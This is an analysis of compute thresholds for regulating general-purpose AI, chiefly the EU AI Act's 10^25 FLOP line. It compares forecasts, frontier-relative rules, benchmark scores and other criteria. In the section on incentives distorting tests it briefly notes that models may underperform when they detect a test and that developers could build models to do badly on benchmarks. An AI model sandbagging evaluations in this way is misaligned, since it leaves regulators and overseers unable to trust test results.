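Training-compute thresholds leave out computation at the time of use partly by design. Erben and colleagues consider inference techniques outside the scope of thresholds aimed at developers, because customers are usually the ones who apply them later. They would count the same techniques when used during training, as with AlphaGo Zero's search. If a developer generates ten answers to a problem during reinforcement learning, all ten can add to the model's total, but ten thousand answers generated later by a customer would not.

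Inference is also harder to observe from outside. A large training run works best in a single data centre, but, as Ord points out, a user can spread inference over many, so methods that detect large clusters could miss it. *Beyond Training* examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and finds that fifteen already have some supporting commercial technology. None would be adequate against a state running its own models, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model to remove its built-in safeguards.

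The AI Act partly makes up for the gap for models above 10^25 FLOP, because their providers must evaluate them and can use a large inference budget to do so. Providers of models below the threshold have no such requirement, however capable extra inference makes those models.

### Replies in defence of the threshold

Defenders of training thresholds can point out that a model has to learn to use long reasoning, as the early plateaus of older models suggest, and that this training counts toward its total. But counting it rarely moves a model across the threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that such training can take few examples and little compute, and DeepSeek's fine-tuning of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model probably added less than 0.1% to that model's total.

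Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning may also appear only when the model is allowed to reason for longer. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* reports that reinforcement learning raised scores on hard mathematics problems by 6 points when the length of reasoning stayed the same. Letting the model reason up to 30 times as long added another 28 points.

The reply is stronger for the largest developers, whose reinforcement learning now takes a great deal of compute. Grok 4's reinforcement learning alone would have used about ten times the EU's threshold. It is disputed whether developers will keep increasing this compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, which would soon become impractical. The estimate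 relies heavily on two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. On a mathematics contest, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that better training methods have probably improved the returns since. If Epoch AI is right, total training compute should keep growing and the threshold should keep covering the leading models, whereas if Ord is right, more of the progress will come from computation that the threshold doesn't count.

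Another defence, that only a few actors can afford very large amounts of inference, holds for widespread use but not for a single task. A company that uses 100 times as much compute per task can serve only 1% as many tasks with the same chips, which limits how quickly a new capability spreads. For a single task, if an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, Ord's 10,000-fold increase brings it to 10 million. At the output prices that Yang and colleagues list, that would cost $12 from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $200 from Claude Opus 5.5. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of AISI's cyber tests, gives an average cost of about $10 for a run with a budget of 50 million tokens. AISI adds that raising the budget takes no particular technical skill.

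Capability that comes from computation at the time of use matters most for misuse because, as Ord observes, someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a small number of tasks. Costs that are prohibitive now may also become affordable. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

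The third possibility is to add a lower threshold. Ord suggests covering every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, plus any model above about 10^24 FLOP whose post-training lets it benefit from heavy inference. This rule would have covered DeepSeek-R1, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it, and Kimi K2.5. Ord concedes that the rule would be more complicated and give fewer clear lines.

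The lower threshold, a tenth of the EU's current one, would also cover far more models. Reasoning training has become so common that the threshold would in practice apply to most new general-purpose models of that size. Small distilled models could still fall below it, such as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. An operation count also can't establish whether a model benefits from heavy inference, since a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to teach a model to do so. A regulator would have to run the model with small and large inference budgets and compare the scores.

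## Where should the line sit, and how should it move?

Where the threshold should sit depends on its purpose. To keep covering every model as capable as the best of early 2023, the EU would have to cut its threshold from 10^25 FLOP to less than 10^24. To cover only the most advanced models at any given time, it would have to raise the threshold and keep raising it about fivefold a year. The European Commission has so far left the threshold unchanged.

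### Two aims that drift apart

Suppose the EU had picked 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, as the compute needed for a particular level of capability. At the rates of progress given earlier (1.9-fold to 2.8-fold a year), the same capability would need between 2 × 10^23 and 9 × 10^23 FLOP by December 2026. A threshold lowered to match would now be close to 10^23, the figure the Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model, and the "systemic risk" category would cover hundreds of models.

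Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a threshold for the most advanced models should rise at the same rate. The ratio between the right thresholds for the two aims grows by a factor of roughly ten or more every year, so no single number can serve both for long.

Erben and colleagues, who favour a threshold for the most advanced models, would count more efficient algorithms as a reason to lower it. They see limited staff as a reason to raise it, along with society's adaptation, since a capability that was dangerous when new may matter less once defenders have it too. They would also raise the threshold if tests of the covered models kept finding little risk, though such results would be no evidence about the models below it.

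The Act leans towards tying the threshold to the most advanced models. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect "the state of the art", and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the leading models. However, the article's two examples of relevant developments would move the threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it because it makes larger training runs affordable.

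Lowering the threshold also brings in old models that nobody worries about. A threshold of 10^24 would cover Falcon 180B, from 2023, but not Llama 3 8B, which is stronger. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could exclude old models by adding a condition on when developers built them, though this would make the rule more complicated. They would lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other powers to deal with capabilities that now take little compute to reach.

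### How many models are above the line now

Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it cannot confidently place below that threshold. Its page showed those figures in November 2026, but its newest models date from mid-2025, so the true number must be higher.

Many of the compute estimates behind the list are uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no numerical estimate. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

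Two models on the list are above 10^26, the threshold used in California and New York: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 that could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI's research summary adds Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, and calls it the largest known training run. Developers have released many leading models since then without saying how much compute they used.

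The number of models above a threshold also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch AI leaves out fine-tuned versions and different releases built on the same large training run. A regulator that counted every version separately would get a much larger number.

The number of models above a fixed threshold can grow quickly. Epoch AI found only two models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but developers released more than 40 in 2023. By May 2025 there were at least 324, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

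### What two forecasts expected

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many models would pass each threshold by the end of 2028. Their method has five steps:

1. Project all the compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year.
2. Assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. Assume that the largest run takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.
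4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when about 90% typically went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
5. Draw models at random until they use up the compute in each size band, count those above each threshold, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times.

The growth rate in the first step depends partly on judgement. Kumar and Manning used two estimates, 3.4-fold a year from one source and 6.3-fold from the historical data, and gave the first three times the weight of the second.

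Epoch AI's forecast, published a month later, first projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of training. It then estimates how many notable models developers will release each year and how their compute will compare with the largest run. Epoch AI dates its figures to the start of a year, so the table places them at the end of the year before. Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges are in brackets.

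| End of | Above 10^25 (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 (Kumar and Manning) | Above 10^26 (Epoch AI) | New that year within a factor of ten of the largest run (Kumar and Manning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | Not given | 15 (7–35) |

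The two forecasts are close for 2026 but differ widely for 2027. Their early agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because both extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models. That database misses many smaller models, so both forecasts will increasingly undercount the models above a threshold as the largest training runs grow far beyond it. Epoch AI's middle scenario has 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, while its cautious scenario has 61 and its aggressive one has 528.

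The last column stays flat because the total amount of compute cancels out. Suppose the largest run takes 20% of a year's training compute, and all models within a factor of ten of it, including the largest, take 90%. The others then share 70%, or 3.5 times the largest run. If they average a third of its size, there are about ten of them, whether the largest run is 10^25 FLOP or 10^28. The stability therefore follows largely from the assumption that developers will keep dividing compute as they did before. The actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, which is steadier than the count above a fixed line but far from constant.

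Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. But they had built the method on data from those same years, and some ranges were very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023, the range was 36 to 128 and the actual number was 54.

The available evidence fits their forecast for 10^25. Epoch AI counted 24 models at the end of 2024 and 33 in mid-2025, almost exactly on course for the forecast of 45 at the end of that year. The evidence for 2026 is only indirect. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the coming months, and the forecast's medians imply about 32 new ones that year.

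The forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 is harder to judge. Only three are known, but most of the gap could be due to companies not disclosing their training compute. Growth may also have been slower than expected, since OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. The Commission's list of models with systemic risk could eventually provide a better test if it included compute figures.

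These counts all differ from the number of models that the AI Office must supervise. Kumar and Manning point out that theirs includes models that developers never offer in the EU. It also leaves out modified models, which could bring duties too, although the Commission's one-third rule has since made that rare. Erben and colleagues made their own forecast for the 10^25 threshold, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide a range to plan staffing around.

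### Raising the line to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their study does not represent the Commission's position.

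A threshold of 10^26 would not keep the number of models above it at 10 to 20 for long. Kumar and Manning's median forecast passes 20 during 2026 and reaches 81 two years later. Erben and colleagues expect this growth and would regularly raise the threshold in line with the size of training runs.

A more serious problem is that the change could exclude some of the most advanced models, which the threshold is meant to pick out. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with numerical estimates, 23 are below 10^26, including GPT-4.5. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025 and one of the best in the world, was above the existing threshold but would probably have been below the new one. The Commission would then have had to designate it individually.

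Llama 3.1 405B would also no longer be covered. It is still as capable as when Meta released it, and anyone can still download it. This matters more for biological weapons than for hacking, because defences against hacking improve faster.

Keeping the line at 10^25 has a drawback too. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 40 newly covered models in 2027 and 48 in 2028, and the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people. But the office need not study every model equally closely. Kumar and Manning suggest lighter duties for less risky models instead of covering fewer models. That seems safer, because a provider whose model stays above the line must still notify the Commission.

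### Tying the line to the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold rises automatically as the largest training runs grow. In the version that Erben and colleagues describe, the threshold is always a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. That run is now Grok 4's, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list are at or above that figure, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, which is exactly at the threshold. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far more capable model from 2025, would fall below it, at 3.4 × 10^25. Both estimates are imprecise, but the example shows a general weakness of the rule. It adjusts for the growth of training runs but not for better algorithms, so it can drop a newer, stronger model and keep an older, weaker one.

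The rule also works only if the regulator knows the size of the largest run. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the leading one in December 2026 would be about 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The rule would then put the line at 5 × 10^26, ten times higher than the known figures suggest. The AI Office may have better information, because providers must send it their estimates. But if it based the threshold on a confidential figure, anyone could multiply the published threshold by ten and learn how much compute the leading company had used.

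Erben and colleagues worry that leading companies could time their disclosures to influence the threshold. If a company announced a run of 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27, exempting most of the company's own smaller models and nearly everyone else's. Basing the threshold on the general trend in large runs, which they suggest as a more robust variant, would make this harder.

For providers, the main drawback is uncertainty, because a competitor's training run can change the legal status of their own model. But the line can only rise, because the largest run on record can only grow. A company that planned a run below the line would not end up above it partway through, but one that had paid for tests and security might learn that the law no longer required them. Kumar and Manning's version reduces this problem by measuring the largest run at the start of a period, such as three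 months, and keeping the line fixed until the period ends.

A frontier-relative rule does not have to drop older models. Epoch AI's database labels a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, and the model keeps that label when larger ones appear. A law could do the same, so that models would not lose their classification while remaining as capable as ever. The regulator's list would keep growing, however. At 14 to 16 new frontier models a year, about 60 would join it from 2025 to 2028, compared with about 140 under a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

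### Changing the number on a schedule

The simplest alternative is to set a fixed threshold and revise it at set times, so that providers know the rule between reviews. But a training run takes two to six months, so a twice-yearly review could change the threshold while a model is in training. Erben and colleagues want regulators to publish an expected range for future thresholds so that providers can plan. They also warn that providers may time their training to suit the review dates.

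The regulator also has to anticipate growth in training compute. If the compute used in training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, it slightly more than doubles in six months, so a threshold that is right at one review will be too low by the next, six months later. EU procedure adds to the delay. The Commission changes the threshold through a delegated act, and after it adopts one, the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object and can extend that by another three. A change could easily take longer to come into force than the interval between reviews.

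The EU could avoid repeated decisions by writing the increases into law in advance, say fivefold every year from 10^26. Providers would know the threshold years ahead. But this would work only if training runs grew on schedule. After two years the threshold would be 2.5 × 10^27, and if the largest run were still at Grok 4's level, it would cover no models at all.

Erben and colleagues recommend reviews twice a year in their summary, though their main text leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react faster but might also surprise providers. They suggest regulators could combine methods, with an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs and a minimum period between ordinary changes. Applying any reduction in the threshold only to training runs that start after the announcement would also protect companies that had planned in good faith.

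### The argument in Brussels

In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The only European developer on Epoch AI's list is France's Mistral, with two models trained using an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt both. No German company is on the list, so Germany presumably has future models in mind.

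The pressure comes from experts as well as from governments with companies to protect. Bertuzzi also reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who often warns about AI's dangers, was among the experts who supported a revision together with a way for providers to rebut the classification. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, has a more basic objection, which changing the number would not address. It argues that thresholds based on a single quantity depart from the technologically neutral approach with which the Act began.

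The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The revision of the Act in July left the threshold at 10^25.

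The same internal note gave low priority to new legislation on the criteria for systemic risk, though LexisNexis adds that this may not rule out such legislation in 2026. Those criteria matter more if the threshold rises, because the Commission would then have to individually designate any dangerous model between the old threshold and the new one.

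## How does a compute figure compare with testing capabilities, and can the two be combined?

Checking an operation count costs a regulator less than testing a model, and the regulator can have the count before the model exists. Tests, however, come closer to measuring what the regulator wants to know. If the regulator uses a compute threshold to choose which models to test, and uses the results to set their developers' obligations, testing can clear most of the harmless models above the threshold but can't find a dangerous model below it.

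### What an outside tester needs

To classify a model by what it can do, an outside body needs access to the model, suitable tasks, enough time and skill to draw out its best performance, and a pass mark. It also has to repeat the tests when the developer changes the model.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets them see the probabilities behind each token or fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets them inspect all of the model's internal calculations. The level of access matters because a model may refuse a question about nerve agents that it is able to answer, and a tester who has only the public product can mistake the refusal for inability.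 Some developers therefore give testers a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse. Fine-tuning is especially useful for testing open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it too.

The European Commission can demand as much access as a provider's own employees have, so in the EU a lack of time is a bigger obstacle to testing than the law. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. They write that testers with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. But if testers have longer, the developer may keep changing the model and release something different from what they saw.

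Test results also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust a model and the software around it, and proposes that findings expire when the conditions behind them change. An operation count stays accurate unless the developer trains the model further.

The same paper defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Outside testing therefore still involves some trust in the developer, as checking a compute figure does.

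### What testing costs

Running a standard benchmark costs little. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives estimated prices for three models in April 2025. *EarthVerse* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents in Earth science, gives costs for ten models, most of them newer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Cheapest model | Most expensive model |
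|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | $0.57 (Llama 3.2 90B) | $81 (GPT-4.5) |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | $1.57 (DeepSeek-R1) | $197 (GPT-4.5) |
| GAIA, hardest level | Long tasks for general assistants | $9.37 (DeepSeek-R1) | $1,265 (GPT-4.5) |
| EarthVerse | Earth science tasks for agents | $43 (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) | $3,272 (Claude Fable 5) |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) adds that running some models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, costs thousands of dollars. That is a lot for a university group but not for a regulator. Even at the highest prices in the table, running all four benchmarks on twenty models would cost less than $100,000.

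Tests for dangerous capabilities cost more because they need specialists. Suppose three testers spend the code's 20 business days examining one model for one hazard, such as hacking. That takes 60 working days, compared with the 15 estimated earlier for checking a declared compute figure. Testing 20 models this way would take about 5.5 full-time staff. Covering all four hazards on the Commission's list would take 22, more than half of the AI Office's safety unit. Checking the same models' compute figures would take about 1.4. The team size is an assumption, but changing it would hardly close the gap.

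### A score for high-impact capabilities

The AI Act already allows classification by testing. Article 51 calls for evaluating high-impact capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but doesn't name any. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests how to do this evaluation. It is in the same Joint Research Centre collection as the compute study by Erben and colleagues. According to the European Commission, Hobbhahn now sits on the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises the AI Office on classification methods.

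The proposal combines scores on six public benchmarks. Four consist of questions or short problems: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (programming). The other two are reduced versions of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, which test agents on software repair and machine-learning engineering. The worked example uses scores on only the first four, for 33 models.

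To weight the benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores along which the models differ most. In the example, one such combination accounts for 69% of the variation. They interpret it as general capability and calculate it as

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

where each result is a fraction between 0 and 1. DeepSeek-V3's results were 0.763, 0.551, 0.662 and 0.884, which gives about 1.81, or 1.83 with unrounded weights. The four benchmarks contribute almost equally once the calculation allows for how widely scores on each one vary, so a plain average would probably rank the models in much the same way. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version along those lines.

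The pass mark is the score of a reference model, which the regulator would choose. For illustration, the study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 0.99.

Weak models would not have to take every test. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would stop there, and minimum scores on GPQA Diamond and MATH would exclude others before the expensive agent tests. As a rule of thumb, no benchmark should cost more than $1,000 or take one skilled person more than three days. Six benchmarks at that limit would cost $6,000 and take 18 working days, slightly more than the 15 days for a compute check. Either method would cost far less than a thorough search for dangerous capabilities.

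Hobbhahn and colleagues give no compute figures, but the estimates from earlier sections show how their classification differs from the 10^25 line.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 10^25 line | Benchmark score | GPT-4o line (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | 1.83 | Above |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Below | 1.11 | Above |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | 0.52 | Below |
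| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | Below | −0.93 | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Below | −2.66 | Below (faulty test) |

The first three models fall on opposite sides of the compute and capability lines. For the two below the compute line, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, this depends on the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues call OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference for July 2025. Neither is in their table, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 2.79. With that as the pass mark, only o1-preview and o3-mini would qualify, and those two models would fall below both lines. Someone still has to decide how capable is too capable, much as someone has to choose the number for a compute threshold.

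### How test results go wrong

DeepSeek-R1 ranks 31st of the 33 models in the study, far below DeepSeek-V3, the older model it was built on. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. A regulator who trusted the score would have cleared one of the strongest models of early 2025 because of a setting in the test software.

Another entry is wrong in the opposite direction. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above o1-preview, but at 8% on MMLU-Pro. The authors filled in a few missing results statistically, and the 73% may be one of them. They describe the whole table as a proof of concept with known failures.

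Removing any one benchmark from the ranking reversed the order of only about 4% of pairs of models. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of benchmarks, but the check can't detect a test set-up that fails for one particular model.

A pass mark also creates close calls. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o's 0.99. Four more correct answers among GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would have put it over the pass mark. If those questions are a sample of many similar ones, a score on them has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, or seven questions, from chance alone. Compute estimates have the same problem near 10^25, so close calls are no reason to prefer either method.

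Saturation is a bigger problem for a law meant to last. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In the study's own table, o3-mini already scores 97% on HumanEval, and Kimi K2.5 has since reached 88% on GPQA Diamond. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore review the benchmarks and pass mark every six months. Replacing a benchmark changes what the overall score measures, so the regulator would have to retest the reference model and recalculate the weights.

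Indices that draw on more tests can last longer. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses an April 2026 snapshot of the Epoch Capabilities Index with 1,470 results from about 165 models, or roughly nine per model. But the paper notes that all such indices are limited because developers know the benchmarks when they train models and because the leading models' scores bunch together.

Keeping the test questions secret would make it harder to train for them, and the United States is trying this. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes an executive order, signed by President Trump in June 2026, that provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (NSA). The benchmarks cover cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening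 Cybersecurity Defenses*. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that developers can volunteer to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The government makes the judgement instead of the company, but nobody outside the government can check it, and a company can avoid the early review by not volunteering.

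Incentives can also distort test results. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that if finding a dangerous capability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. Heim and Koessler add that companies can choose favorable tests or build models that do badly on particular benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues think reputation would discourage this, since customers see the same scores. They would let the regulator's result override the company's if the regulator obtained a better one. Models may underperform when they detect a test.

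Finally, developers can test partly trained versions of a model, but they can't test anything before training begins. At that stage they can only forecast its capabilities, and Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls capability evaluations the best metric but concedes that benchmarks saturate and are replaced, which leaves too little legal certainty to rely on them fully. It proposes a capability test as an optional alternative to compute, and a higher compute threshold of 10^26. If the test were optional, each provider could use whichever criterion exempted its model. This would help providers of weak models above the compute threshold, but no provider of a strong model below the threshold would volunteer to have it tested.

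### Effective compute, users and company size

Effective compute is an operation count adjusted for better methods. Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and matching its performance with 2023 methods would have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The model's effective compute relative to 2023 is then 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The simplest adjustment multiplies the raw count by the average progress in training efficiency since a reference model, such as GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. At the estimated rates of 1.9-fold to 2.8-fold a year, its effective compute was between 1.0 × 10^25 and 2.0 × 10^25, just above the EU's threshold. But the same adjustment gives Llama 3.1 405B, the weaker model, between 9 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26. An average rate doesn't account for one company training far more efficiently than another. To include that difference, a regulator would have to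 test each model's performance and convert the result into FLOP, so the adjusted figure wouldn't replace testing.

Heim and Koessler similarly write that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure behind it. Researchers have not agreed on which measure to use or when in a model's development to apply it. Publishing effective compute alongside raw compute could also show competitors how far a company's algorithms had advanced. Heim and Koessler find effective compute promising but recommend against using it in regulation for now. Companies can already use it internally, for example to decide when to pause training and run safety tests.

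The number of users indicates a different kind of risk. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that a biased chatbot used by millions of people can gradually shift public opinion, even if it is far from the most capable. They accept that wide use alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, but think it is almost certainly causing milder harms now.

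They would have providers report each month how many people sent a given model more than a set number of requests through an app, a website or a programming interface. Outside data can't replace these reports, because download counts and search traffic measure popularity rather than use, and survey respondents seldom know which version of a model they are using. Röttger and colleagues suggest that reach should matter only when a model has millions of users, far more than the 10,000 business users at which the AI Act presumes a high impact on the market. They don't count people who run a model privately for themselves, which is sensible for measuring influence on public opinion but leaves out someone who downloads a model to get help with a weapon.

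Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that leading companies change more slowly than leading models, so lawmakers could update the criterion less often. Regulators would not need to decide what counts as a new model or which operations belong to it. A covered company would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. The rules could also cover dangers that no model-based criterion addresses, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages a company's security systems.

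Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have tests for firms under common control, and an AI developer large enough to matter would struggle to hide. The second, more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities might spread to companies far behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to it.

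A capable model can cost little to train. DeepSeek-V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, about 0.6% of the proposed spending threshold, although the company's total research spending would have been higher. The threshold would also miss almost everyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model. Spending can be easier to check than compute because large companies already have auditors, but both figures depend equally on what the rules include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that loose rules would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work, such as discarded training runs.

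| Criterion | Can an outsider check it? | When is it available? | How well does it indicate danger? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Fairly well, with the provider's records | Before training | Roughly, and less well as methods improve | Efficient and distilled models |
| General benchmarks | Yes, with access to the model | Once there is a model to test | Fairly well for overall ability | Specific hazards |
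| Dangerous-capability tests | Only with deep access, specialists and weeks of work | Once there is a model to test | Better than the others | Abilities that testers fail to draw out |
| Effective compute | Poorly, for lack of an agreed measure | Once there is a model to test | As well as the performance measure behind it | Whatever that measure misses |
| Number of users | Mostly through providers' reports | After release | Well for bias, poorly for weapons | Dangerous models with few users |
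| Company spending or revenue | Fairly well, from accounts | Before training | Weakly for any one model | Capable models from small companies |

Training compute and company size are the only criteria in the table that are available before training. California's SB 53 uses both, much like the hybrids that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss as an intermediate step. But a law that imposes its fuller duties only when both the model and the company are large misses every case that either criterion would miss alone. It would cover more cases if meeting either criterion were enough.

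### Compute first, tests second

In Heim and Koessler's two-stage design, crossing a compute threshold triggers tests and provisional precautions, and the test results determine the developer's lasting duties. This reduces the incentive problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, because a developer above the threshold has to run the tests whatever they might reveal and can't avoid regulation by choosing not to test.

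Suppose this design had applied in 2024, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Meta knows before training that Llama 3.1 405B will use about 3.8 × 10^25, so it notifies the regulator and protects the weights during training. When the model is ready, it scores 0.52 on the general benchmarks, well below GPT-4o. Specialists then test it for particular dangers. Because Meta plans to publish the weights, they also fine-tune the model to see what others could make it do. If they find little, the regulator lifts the precautions. Meta has lost a few weeks and paid for the tests, but a harmless model is not permanently restricted.

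Training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so DeepSeek has no duty to notify anyone and the model isn't tested, even though it would have scored 1.83. The regulator therefore examines the weaker model closely but not the stronger one, unless it learns about DeepSeek-V3 some other way and can designate it individually, as the Commission can.

To illustrate the general pattern, suppose that 20 of 200 new models are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 16 of the dangerous models and 34 of the 180 harmless ones for testing. The tests then correctly identify 14 of the 16 dangerous models and wrongly flag 3 of the 34 harmless ones.

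| | Compute alone | Compute, then tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models the regulator has to test | 0 | 50 |
| Harmless models with heavy duties | 34 | 3 |
| Dangerous models without heavy duties | 4 | 6 |

Testing removes most of the false alarms, and the regulator tests 50 models instead of 200. But the number of missed dangerous models rises from four to six, because testing can only remove models from the list that the compute threshold produces. The threshold therefore has to be low enough that few dangerous models fall below it. A threshold set to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as Erben and colleagues recommend, suits a regulator with few staff, but the regulator then has to catch more dangerous models using its other powers.

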